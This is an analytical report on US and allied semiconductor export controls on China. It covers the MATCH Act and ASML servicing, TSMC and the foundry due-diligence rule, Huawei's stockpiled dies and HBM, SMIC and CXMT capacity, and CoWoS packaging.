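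Lawmakers softened the bill within weeks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time and drops the requirement that officials refuse all applications to service machines. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the substitute 36 to 8 on 22 April. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, is closer to the original bill.

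| | House bill, as introduced | House substitute, as offered | Senate bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Servicing in covered fabs | Licence required, applications refused | Licence required | Licence required, applications refused |

The House substitute no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong in its definition of covered fabs, although Tom's Hardware reported that all five companies remained in the revised draft. The substitute would still cover their fabs that make advanced chips, but officials would have to establish which fabs those are. That could be difficult at Hua Hong now that SMIC is licensing advanced processes to it.

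It is also unclear how strictly the government would treat parts. ChinaTalk finds the bill vague about whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers if ASML could not install them, and expects the administration to enforce only the minimum. Yet the House texts restrict components as well as complete machines, and the substitute directs officials to consider specifically deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers. These priorities are sensible, because a service ban that still allowed light sources would leave Chinese engineers with only the easier part of maintaining the machines.

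The deadlines also give Chinese fabs time to stockpile parts. If the act became law in mid-December 2026 with the House timetable, the deadline would fall in August 2027, or in October with the extension. The bill has been public since April 2026, so by then the fabs would have had 16 to 18 months to prepare. If they received parts at twice the rate they used them over that period, they could store enough for another 16 to 18 months, about as long as the longest forecast of decline in yields. None of the three texts caps sales before the deadline, and they require officials to report on steps against stockpiling only if those officials want the extension.

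Chinese fabs may also have bought machines to store. According to IO+, CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV scanners for three years of expansion. The companies could also use those scanners for spare parts.

### Dutch opposition and the defence bill

The Netherlands, where ASML is based, wants to stop the act. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing in November that he aimed to make sure it would not pass (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Dutch government had already told POLITICO that the act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch regard export licensing as a national responsibility and prefer to decide case by case.

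Other European governments have backed them. tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją* (*EU urges the US not to restrict exports of ASML equipment to China*) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to coordinate their controls rather than have them imposed. A French minister warned that the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered.

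Congress moved ahead with the act anyway. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The final text was not yet public, but Eastland's sources said companies would need American permission to service restricted machines and would not face an outright ban. The Economist gives the allies' deadline as eight months, which matches the 240 days in the House substitute.

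The Dutch rejected the servicing concession the same day, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* (*ASML: the Netherlands rejects the US compromise on the MATCH Act*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said they would consider how to counter the act if it passed. A licence requirement would still let Washington block a Dutch company from servicing Dutch machines.

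Some American critics would rather leave the decision to the president. The opinion piece *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by Amuse on X, argues that fixed deadlines and conditions prevent him from offering the Dutch something in return for cooperation. It notes that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the act with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. Supporters could answer that allies have had four years to follow the rules of October 2022, and that a threat written into law is more credible than one a president can drop.

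### What ASML could lose

China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026, according to Zhang. Total sales for 2026 are expected to be €44 billion to €45 billion, according to Aktiencheck.de's *ASML Aktie*, of which about €9 billion would come from China. Most of the revenue from China is for new machines. ASML's service revenue there is usually estimated at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

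In November, IO+ attributed a much higher estimate to ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, who reportedly warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%. On ASML's expected sales for 2026, the lost revenue would be €6 billion to €7 billion. Dassen's estimate probably includes lost sales of new machines, because servicing alone could hardly account for so much. A second aktiencheck.de article titled *ASML Aktie* (2026) reports that services make up about a quarter of ASML's revenue worldwide, or about €11 billion in 2026. Even if a fifth of that came from China, it would be only about €2.2 billion.

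ASML might soon replace some of those sales by selling the machines to other customers, since it expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed its planned capacity. It could not replace the service revenue that way, because the scanners already in China would stay there. ASML would also face conflicting laws. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

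### Would repairs teach China to build scanners?

The lithography practitioner @lithos_graphein argues that a servicing ban could help China develop its own scanners. As Hardwareluxx reports the argument, Chinese companies would take over the maintenance, recruit ASML's local staff and collect detailed data from the machines. A company can build a prototype without this knowledge, but it needs experience of continuous production to make a reliable product. The Economist names Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, as the likely beneficiary. The company could hire ASML's former engineers and take the machines apart.

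CNAS replies that China has a limited number of highly skilled lithography engineers, who cannot repair old scanners and develop new ones at the same time. This reply is most convincing for the first few years. After that, the engineers would have learned a good deal from the repairs, and China could have trained more.

An engineer who keeps an ageing scanner aligned learns how its sensors, stages and software work together, and Chinese toolmakers need that knowledge. But replacing a laser or lens does not teach the engineer how to manufacture one.

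Chinese engineers may also be able to study the machines now. Asia Times quotes a claim by Brandon Weichert, an editor at The National Interest, that Chinese technicians broke a DUV scanner by taking it apart and then asked ASML to repair it. Nobody has verified the story. If it is true, ASML's support makes such experiments less risky, because the owner can hope to have a damaged machine repaired. After a ban, a botched experiment could leave the owner without a working scanner, but owners could freely take apart machines that were already beyond repair.

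Repair work would teach Chinese companies to repair scanners, even if it never taught them to build one, and that would weaken the ban. Better repairs would lower the loss rate, so China would need fewer new machines each year to keep its fleet from shrinking.

The Hardwareluxx article says it is too early to tell which effect would be stronger, and favours considering restrictions on particular advanced fabs instead of a general ban. Such restrictions would leave ASML's engineers working in most of the country, with less reason to join a Chinese competitor. But China could then send parts and engineers from the permitted fabs to the restricted ones.

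### Permission instead of a ban

With a licence requirement instead of an outright ban, the United States could refuse service to fabs that make Huawei's AI chips and allow it for fabs that make chips for cars. It could also require ASML's engineers to install every part themselves and take the old one away, which would make stockpiling and diversion harder.

Lithos Graphien suggested another condition in 2024, under which ASML could use a remote software update to reduce a scanner's precision to the level that export rules allow, and restore it if the rules changed. A reader objected that Chinese engineers could probably undo the change. The permitted level was also no stricter than the 2.5 nm of the NXT:1980i, so officials would have to tighten it to affect AI chips.

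Servicing also makes the machines easier to monitor. Lithos Graphien writes that no Chinese company can run these scanners in secret, because ASML keeps track of every machine. Its records would be very useful to inspectors estimating how many AI chips China could produce, but inspectors would lose them if ASML had to leave.

The compromise's effect would depend largely on how officials used the licences. Trading Center stresses that being allowed to apply for a licence does not guarantee getting one, and that delays matter too. If Washington refused every application, the compromise would have the same effect as the original ban. If it approved nearly all of them, the scanners would keep running much as they do now, but Chinese fabs would still have a strong reason to stockpile parts and train their own engineers.

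## Leading-edge fabrication at TSMC

TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI processors, including the main accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, even though Samsung and Intel can buy the same EUV machines. It took roughly 70% of the world's foundry revenue in 2025, and its share of AI processors is higher. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 23 million of its older H100s. It expects Huawei to ship 1.5 million Ascend accelerators, equal to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia would ship that much computing power in two weeks. Some of Huawei's chips also contain TSMC dies.

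The governments of Taiwan and the United States can restrict whom TSMC supplies. Taiwan has direct authority over the company, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of buyers to which exports require a licence. The United States can use the foreign direct product rule.

### What a rival foundry would need

A new foundry needs machines, trained staff, good yields and customers, and each is hard to get without the others. Engineers raise yields by running wafers, finding defects and adjusting hundreds of steps, so a foundry with many orders learns faster than one with few. But customers prefer a foundry whose yields are already high.

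Customers also design each chip for one foundry's process, using a library of small ready-made circuits built for that process. STEEL Team and colleagues note that TSMC offers two libraries for its N6 process, one for density and one for speed. They found only one library in Huawei's phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process. They suspect SMIC has fewer because it has fewer customers and China's design software is more limited.

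A designer who changes foundries has to redo much of the layout, order new masks and test the chip again. Nvidia has done this between generations, using Samsung for its 2020 gaming processors and going back to TSMC for the next ones. It could not switch foundries at short notice for a chip already in production.

Samsung began 3 nm production in 2022, slightly before TSMC, but struggled with yields. In July 2025, Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion worth of AI chips from Samsung's new plant in Texas. Intel makes its own Panther Lake PC processors on 18A, its most advanced process. Neither company has shown that it can make a leading data-centre accelerator in Nvidia's quantities.

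TSMC is also building plants outside Taiwan, but it introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first. Its first Arizona plant started volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024 and had made a wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors by October 2025. The dies still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, makes older kinds of chips.

### Huawei after 2020

Before a US rule cut off its supply from TSMC, Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, one of the first customers for its 5 nm process. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* says TSMC made the main die of the original Ascend 910 until September 2020. The US had announced the rule in May, with 120 days' grace for orders already under way, and Huawei used the time to build up stocks.

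Huawei then had to redesign the Ascend die for SMIC's first 7 nm process. It used Qualcomm processors, which export controls limited to 4G, in its flagship phones until it brought back its own chips in late 2023. Huawei still has no full substitute for TSMC, because SMIC's N+3 process is less dense than the 5 nm process Huawei was already using at TSMC in 2020.

Nvidia's new Rubin processor uses a TSMC process with 224 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice the density of SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser than N+3, and expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead through 2030.

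### The stored dies

Huawei got a large supply of TSMC dies after the cut-off by ordering through intermediaries. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts the total at more than 2.9 million, and McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives nearly three million, made in 2023 and 2024. Tom's Hardware reports a CSIS estimate of two million but finds several errors in the CSIS account. The higher figure seems more reliable, though both are outside estimates.

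An Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The 2025 chips therefore contained about 1.46 million dies, and the 2024 chips at least half a million. If Huawei lost a fifth of the dies in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, it needed about 2.5 million for the two years, and the TSMC stock could have covered all of them.

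Nobody outside the companies knows how many it did cover. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. His evidence is that Huawei's new Ascend 950, planned for 2026, has less processing power than the 910C. But Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had the memory to use.

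The US government's estimate for 2025 was much lower. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, put Huawei's production capacity at 200,000 Ascend chips or fewer, according to The National (2025). Patel and colleagues consider that figure far too low. Part of the disagreement may be about what to count, because a company with stored dies can ship far more chips than its domestic foundry could support.

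The model of stockpiles gives a rough idea of the delay. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity for Ascend production by the end of 2025, which makes the time to substitute about five years, at least in quantity. At the 2025 rate of use, 2.9 million dies last two years:

W = T − P/u ≈ 5 − 2 = 3 years

Because the dies arrived late, shipments were low for the first three years, from about 2021 to 2023. They then rose in both 2024 and 2025, which made the cut-off look weaker than it was. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock of dies to run out within nine months and SMIC to be able to take over by then.

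### SMIC's output in 2026

Estimates of how many advanced wafers SMIC can process differ by a factor of two or more. Patel and colleagues forecast a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 for 7 nm and better, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. The investment bank Jefferies estimated nearly 50,000 for 2025. But Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts the whole country's output in February at under 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Some of the gap may be the difference between capacity and output.

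Even the lowest figure would be enough for Huawei's current AI chips, because Huawei has made its dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks that yield was the likely reason. If 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, as it assumes, the same density of defects gives these results for the accelerators:

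| | 910C die | 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |

A wafer yields more than three times as many good dies at the smaller size, and their total area is about twice as large. Using smaller dies may be how Huawei can make AI chips on N+3, even though TechInsights considers the process unsuitable for large chips.

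Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.7 million good dies if a fifth of the dies are lost in packaging. At 50 good dies per wafer, that takes about 4,500 wafers a month. This would be under a tenth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC, and nearly a quarter of the national output that Nikkei reported.

These estimates fit poorly with Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million dies for 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips implies about three million dies. The target even includes dies already in storage, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Huawei may have beaten its plan by a wide margin, or at least one of the figures may be wrong.

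SMIC's advanced lines also serve other customers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. Patel and colleagues explain that phone processors have been better business for SMIC because small dies yield well. Memory supply also limits Huawei's production, so some extra wafers would not become finished accelerators.

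Export controls have given SMIC the customers that a new foundry normally struggles to win. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* calls SMIC the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm chips. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC ran its fabs at 93.7% of capacity and was raising prices. Much of the growth came from power-management and other supporting chips for AI data centres, so its record revenue is weak evidence about its accelerator output.

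### Yield and cost against TSMC

Morgan Stanley forecast that about 30% of SMIC's AI dies would work by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech. CNAS estimated a similar yield, 26%, for SMIC's 7 nm process. For 5 nm, AEI cites yields as low as 20% and costs 40% to 50% above TSMC's. A Korean analyst quoted on the industry forum SemiWiki expects yields of about 30%, compared with more than 90% at TSMC, and a price 50% higher than TSMC's. Many reports repeat similar numbers, which may come from only a few original estimates.

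If the extra cost is per wafer, the difference per working die is much larger:

cost ratio = (SMIC wafer cost / TSMC wafer cost) × (TSMC yield / SMIC yield)

If an SMIC wafer costs 1.5 times as much as a TSMC wafer, and yields are 30% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC, a working SMIC die costs 4.5 times as much as TSMC's. If SMIC's yield is 20%, it costs almost seven times as much. A company that could buy from either would choose TSMC, but Huawei can't buy from TSMC, and Beijing can subsidise the difference. The higher cost therefore doesn't stop SMIC from replacing TSMC, although it limits how much computing power China gets for its money.

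### What a foundry can see

A foundry receives the layout of every chip it makes and knows how many wafers each customer orders. Inspectors could calculate the number of working dies by multiplying the number of wafers by the dies per wafer and the share that work, then compare the result with the number that reach the packaging company. Any missing dies would have been stored or diverted.

The Huawei case shows that this wafer count is of little use without knowing the real buyer. At 80 dies per wafer, making 2.9 million Ascend dies takes about 36,000 wafers even if every die works. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company that Epoch describes as a shell. TSMC had a record of every wafer but apparently did not know that they were for Huawei. The scheme became public in October 2024, after analysts took apart an Ascend 910B and found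 a TSMC die.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due-diligence rule. It applies to foundries and to companies that package and test chips for others. When they export an advanced logic chip, officials presume it is a restricted data-centre chip that needs a licence.

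JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome the presumption that a chip is restricted. An approved or authorised chip designer can attest that the chip falls below the restricted level. Otherwise, either the foundry or an approved packaging company must package the chip outside China and confirm its transistor count. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, but it rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

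A rough calculation shows why the rule counts transistors in the finished package. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm accelerator from 2020, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, a 665-square-millimetre Ascend die would have about 44 billion, well over the limit. A 400-square-millimetre die would have about 26 billion and pass on its own, but two of them in one package would not. A foundry that sends bare dies elsewhere for packaging cannot check the package's total by itself.

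### Where the rule stands and what it misses

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw a wider set of AI chip rules issued the same week as this one, but the announcement did not cover this rule.

Until 13 April 2026, designers based in Taiwan and certain allied countries could temporarily count as authorised if they gave the foundry information about themselves and their customers. Now, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a designer keeps this status for only 180 days after applying for full approval. A company that applied on 13 April therefore lost the status on 10 October unless officials had approved it by then, so slow decisions could leave honest designers without the easier route. Foundries also have to file quarterly reports on authorised designers.

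According to TrendForce, CSIS has warned that approved companies might order from TSMC on Huawei's behalf because it would be profitable, and that Huawei could try the same at Samsung or Intel. Officials could look for orders that a company's known sales don't explain, but a company with a real business could hide a modest number of extra wafers.

The rule also does little to restrict chips that support accelerators, such as network switches and server processors. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still gets both from TSMC through shell companies, including a processor made on the 5 nm process. If they are right, SMIC has more capacity for Ascend dies. Legal orders can also free capacity at SMIC, which does not have to make the phone chips that Xiaomi and Oppo have ordered from TSMC.

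American officials cannot use the rule to count what SMIC makes for Huawei. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei is also building its own fabs and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. As production moves into these plants, foreign governments will have to rely more on teardowns, data on equipment purchases and intelligence to estimate China's output.

### How long lost capacity takes to restore

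On 3 April 2024, Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years. TSMC evacuated some of its fabs and scrapped some wafers, but more than 70% of its machines were running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. None of its EUV machines was damaged. TSMC estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion, or a little under $100 million, after insurance.

The quick recovery depended on intact buildings, working machines and experienced staff nearby. The earthquake's epicentre was off the east coast, and TSMC's main fabs are in the west. Replacing a destroyed fab would take years. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there about four and a half years later. The Kumamoto plant took less than three years from the start of construction to reach volume production, but it uses older processes.

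At Nvidia's 2026 rate of output, a three-day stoppage would reduce output by the equivalent of about 190,000 H100s, and a three-year stoppage by 69 million. Destroying a fab would also destroy the unfinished wafers inside it, some of which would have had months of work done on them. Other foundries could take over production only to the extent that they had spare machines and a version of the chip designed for their own process.

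Existing data centres would keep running, so the disruption would first affect growth, as a ban on chip sales would, but the countries that rely on TSMC would bear the harm. The damage could spread well beyond AI. Akimitsu cites a study of the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which found that the disruption reached suppliers and customers and had a sizeable effect on the whole economy.

TSMC is useful against Huawei because it would take a long time to replace, but the same delay is a danger to the United States and its allies. A war or blockade around Taiwan could cut off most of their new AI processors, while SMIC's fabs on the mainland might keep working. Cutting Chinese AI companies off from TSMC also gives Beijing less to lose if TSMC's production stops, though many other Chinese companies still depend on Taiwanese chips.

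More TSMC plants abroad would reduce this danger without creating a rival company that could sell to Huawei. Inspectors would have more sites to watch, but all of them would belong to one company, and the plants in Arizona would be directly subject to American law. The plants abroad would protect buyers only if they could keep running without engineers, materials and packaging from Taiwan.

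## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

A processor die becomes an AI chip only when a packaging company joins it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2026 both the memory and the packaging were scarce worldwide, and a handful of companies supplied nearly all of each.

A scarce step in the supply chain may be only a bottleneck, which limits output today but which more spending can relieve within a year or two. At a chokepoint, more spending does not raise output that quickly, because someone else controls the knowledge, the machines or the permission to buy. A step can be a chokepoint for Huawei even if it is only a bottleneck for Nvidia.

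### How a memory stack works

HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches tiny vertical holes through each die and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry signals and power up and down the stack. The manufacturer then thins the dies to hundredths of a millimetre, stacks 8 or 12 of them and joins them with microscopic solder bumps.

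The stack is fast because its connection to the processor is very wide. HBM3E, the type that earned most HBM revenue in mid-2026, has 1,024 data lines that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. That gives

1,024 × 9.6 billion / 8 ≈ 1.23 trillion bytes

a second, or 1.23 terabytes (TB). So many fine wires only work over very short distances, which is why the stack sits right beside the processor.

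Stacking the dies is easier than making them with an advanced DRAM process, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. But each added die brings another chance of a fault that ruins the whole stack. If each die has a 97% chance of being added without a fault, 78% of 8-die stacks work (0.97⁸) and 69% of 12-die stacks do. At 85% per die, only 27% of 8-die stacks work.

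SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. The same three companies lead the market for ordinary DRAM. A newcomer would need a modern DRAM process, high stacking yields and the approval of chip designers, who test samples before committing to a supplier. It would also need a lot of factory space, since HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026).

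### What a chip loses without HBM

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Huawei sells two versions of its Ascend 950 with the same processor dies but different memory, so comparing them shows how much the memory matters. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR's memory runs at 1.6 TB a second and the 950DT's at 4 TB a second.

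If a model fills 100 gigabytes (GB), the 950PR needs at least 0.0625 seconds to read it once, so it can generate at most 16 tokens a second for one user, compared with 40 for the 950DT. Both chips can serve several users with each read, which raises their total output, but the 950DT stays faster as long as memory speed is the limit.

Slow memory matters much less when a model processes a user's prompt, because the chip can handle many tokens each time it fetches the parameters. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for that job. A chip without HBM is still useful, but it loses more than half its speed at generating the response, the other main job in running a model, and is poorly suited to training.

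Huawei describes the memory in both versions as its own kind of HBM, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) lists a 950PR card with 112 GB of it. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. Its evidence is a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. The photograph may not be genuine, but the memory's low speed is also consistent with LPDDR.

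### Thirteen million stacks

On 2 December 2024 the US government restricted HBM sales to China. It relies on the foreign direct product rule to reach the two South Korean suppliers.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks in the last few months of 2024, presumably because they expected the controls. It assumes that 80% went to Huawei and that a fifth of Huawei's chips fail in packaging. Its estimate of how long the stockpile lasts is easy to retrace:

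1. Huawei's share is 10.4 million stacks of 16 GB each.
2. An Ascend 910B uses four stacks. Making 300,000 working ones takes 1.5 million stacks, including those lost in packaging.
3. A 910C uses eight. Making the 610,000 of late 2024 and 2025 takes 6.1 million.
4. That leaves 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

Huawei could therefore make about 1.2 million chips from the stockpile, which lasts about two years. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. The estimate of Huawei's whole production for that year shows how little of it depends on Chinese HBM:

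| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are the least reliable. Epoch AI derives them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung memory distributors, and calls the result highly speculative.

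Price alone is unlikely to stop the smuggling. At $15 per GB, which Epoch AI considers a low price, the 96 GB in a 950DT costs about $1,400. Reuters' sources say HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. At four times the price, the memory would cost about $5,800, adding a little over a fifth to the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole chip. Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% in 2026, partly because of memory costs. Finding enough stacks to smuggle is harder than paying for them. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

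### CXMT's progress

China's best hope for replacing foreign HBM is CXMT, a company founded in Hefei in 2016 that now has about a tenth of the world's DRAM revenue. It started making HBM2, an older type, in 2024. By October 2025 it had sent samples of the newer HBM3 to Huawei, and DigiTimes reported that analysts considered CXMT three to four years behind the leaders. CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, but Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relayed a Korean report that the company was still testing it and would probably miss that date.

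In late October 2026, Reuters reported that CXMT would start limited production of HBM3E within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. These details come from two unnamed people, and CXMT did not comment. A month later, Tom's Hardware still found no Chinese company able to make HBM in volume.

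The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. At a yield of 25%, 30,000 wafers produce as much usable memory as about 11,000 would at SK Hynix's yield of 70%. If CXMT met the forecast and also raised its yield to 70% by the end of 2028, its usable output would grow more than ninefold in two years. The higher yield would contribute almost as much to that growth as the extra wafers.

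CXMT has plenty of money. According to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026), it made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and had raised 66.6 billion yuan by selling shares in July. Most of that profit comes from a worldwide memory shortage that AI data centres helped cause, so the AI boom that makes HBM scarce is also funding a Chinese substitute.

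The boom also gives CXMT a reason to keep making ordinary memory. Its main business had a gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026. A wafer used for HBM yields less memory, and CXMT currently has to discard or rework most of it. The prospectus for its share sale lists no HBM project. But CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least $2.5 billion, due by the end of 2026, so it seems serious about HBM.

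Other Chinese companies are further behind. XMC, a foundry in Wuhan, has been building a small HBM line since early 2024, with no confirmed production. Fujian Jinhua, the memory maker that lost its American tool suppliers in 2018, has recovered and now processes 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, about 90% of them for Huawei. But it makes an old type of DRAM and has not shown that it can make HBM.

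Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone would let Huawei make just under a million H100 equivalents in 2028, only slightly more than the 880,000 it is making in 2026 with every kind of memory it can get. Domestic HBM would therefore not support Huawei's current output until about 2028, three to four years after the controls took effect. The stockpile covers about two of those years. The HBM controls therefore constrain Huawei most for one to two years, from about the start of 2027, and Huawei can reduce their effect by making more chips like the 950PR.

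The controls remain useful for longer if a government cares about the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Nvidia would make nearly a hundred million H100 equivalents in 2028, so a million would be only about 1% of its output. Even if China's HBM production grew 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, which Epoch AI considers optimistic, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030.

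### How TSMC packages an AI chip

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which describes the order of the work:

1. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers. An interposer is a flat piece of silicon with dense copper wiring and vertical vias, usually without any transistors.
2. Machines place tested processor dies and memory stacks on the interposers and solder them down. This is the "chip on wafer" part.
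3. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer until the vias show, and cuts the wafer into modules.
4. It mounts each module on a substrate, a small board with coarser wiring that connects the chip to the rest of the server.
5. Testers check the finished package.

The interposer lets a designer build a chip larger than any single die. A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 850 square millimetres, the reticle limit. TSMC now makes packages about five times that size and plans to reach 14 times in 2028.

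TSMC does about 90% of this kind of packaging and for years has had more orders than it can fill. Estimates of its 2026 capacity range from 106,000 wafers a month (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*) to more than 130,000 (Asianet Newsable, *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?*, 2026). The lower figure may be the average for the year and the higher one the capacity at year-end. TSMC is reportedly considering raising prices by 10% to 20%.

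Expansion has become slower. New equipment used to arrive in three to six months and can now take up to eight. Testing also takes longer. A Blackwell processor occupies a tester for three to four times as long as Nvidia's previous generation did, and a Rubin may need up to seven times as long.

Larger packages also use up the new capacity. Analysts expect TSMC to double its packaging capacity between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. If every package grew from 5.5 to 14 times the reticle limit in that time, TSMC would need about two and a half times as many wafers to make the same number of packages, so it would make fewer packages even with double the capacity. Total computing power could still rise, because each package would contain much more silicon.

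### Other ways to package a chip

Customers who cannot get enough CoWoS are turning to other companies. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* (*TSMC's CoWoS expansion still can't keep up with AI demand, and orders spill over to others*) gives analysts' forecasts for ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and Intel. The table converts them all to CoWoS wafers a month:

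| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 106,000–130,000 | 200,000–227,000 | 260,000 |
| ASE, Amkor and others | – | – | 110,000 |
| Intel | – | 15,000–20,000 | 40,000–45,000 |

If these forecasts are right, TSMC's share will fall from about 90% to 63% by the end of 2028, or to 70% if the 110,000 already includes Intel. TSMC could lose that much share in a few years even while doubling its own capacity, so this is a step that other companies can learn.

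Intel's method, EMIB-T, replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate only where two dies need to connect, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026). The method suits the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Intel said in July that EMIB-T was meeting its yield and reliability targets, and that the company was preparing to scale up for products due in 2027.

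In Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says he doubts that any other company can now produce packages at five times the reticle limit, and hints that TSMC would help customers whose supply from Intel fell short. TSMC and Intel are both promoting their own products, and the chips due in 2027 will be a better test than either company's claims. TSMC may keep its lead in the largest packages for longer than the capacity forecasts suggest.

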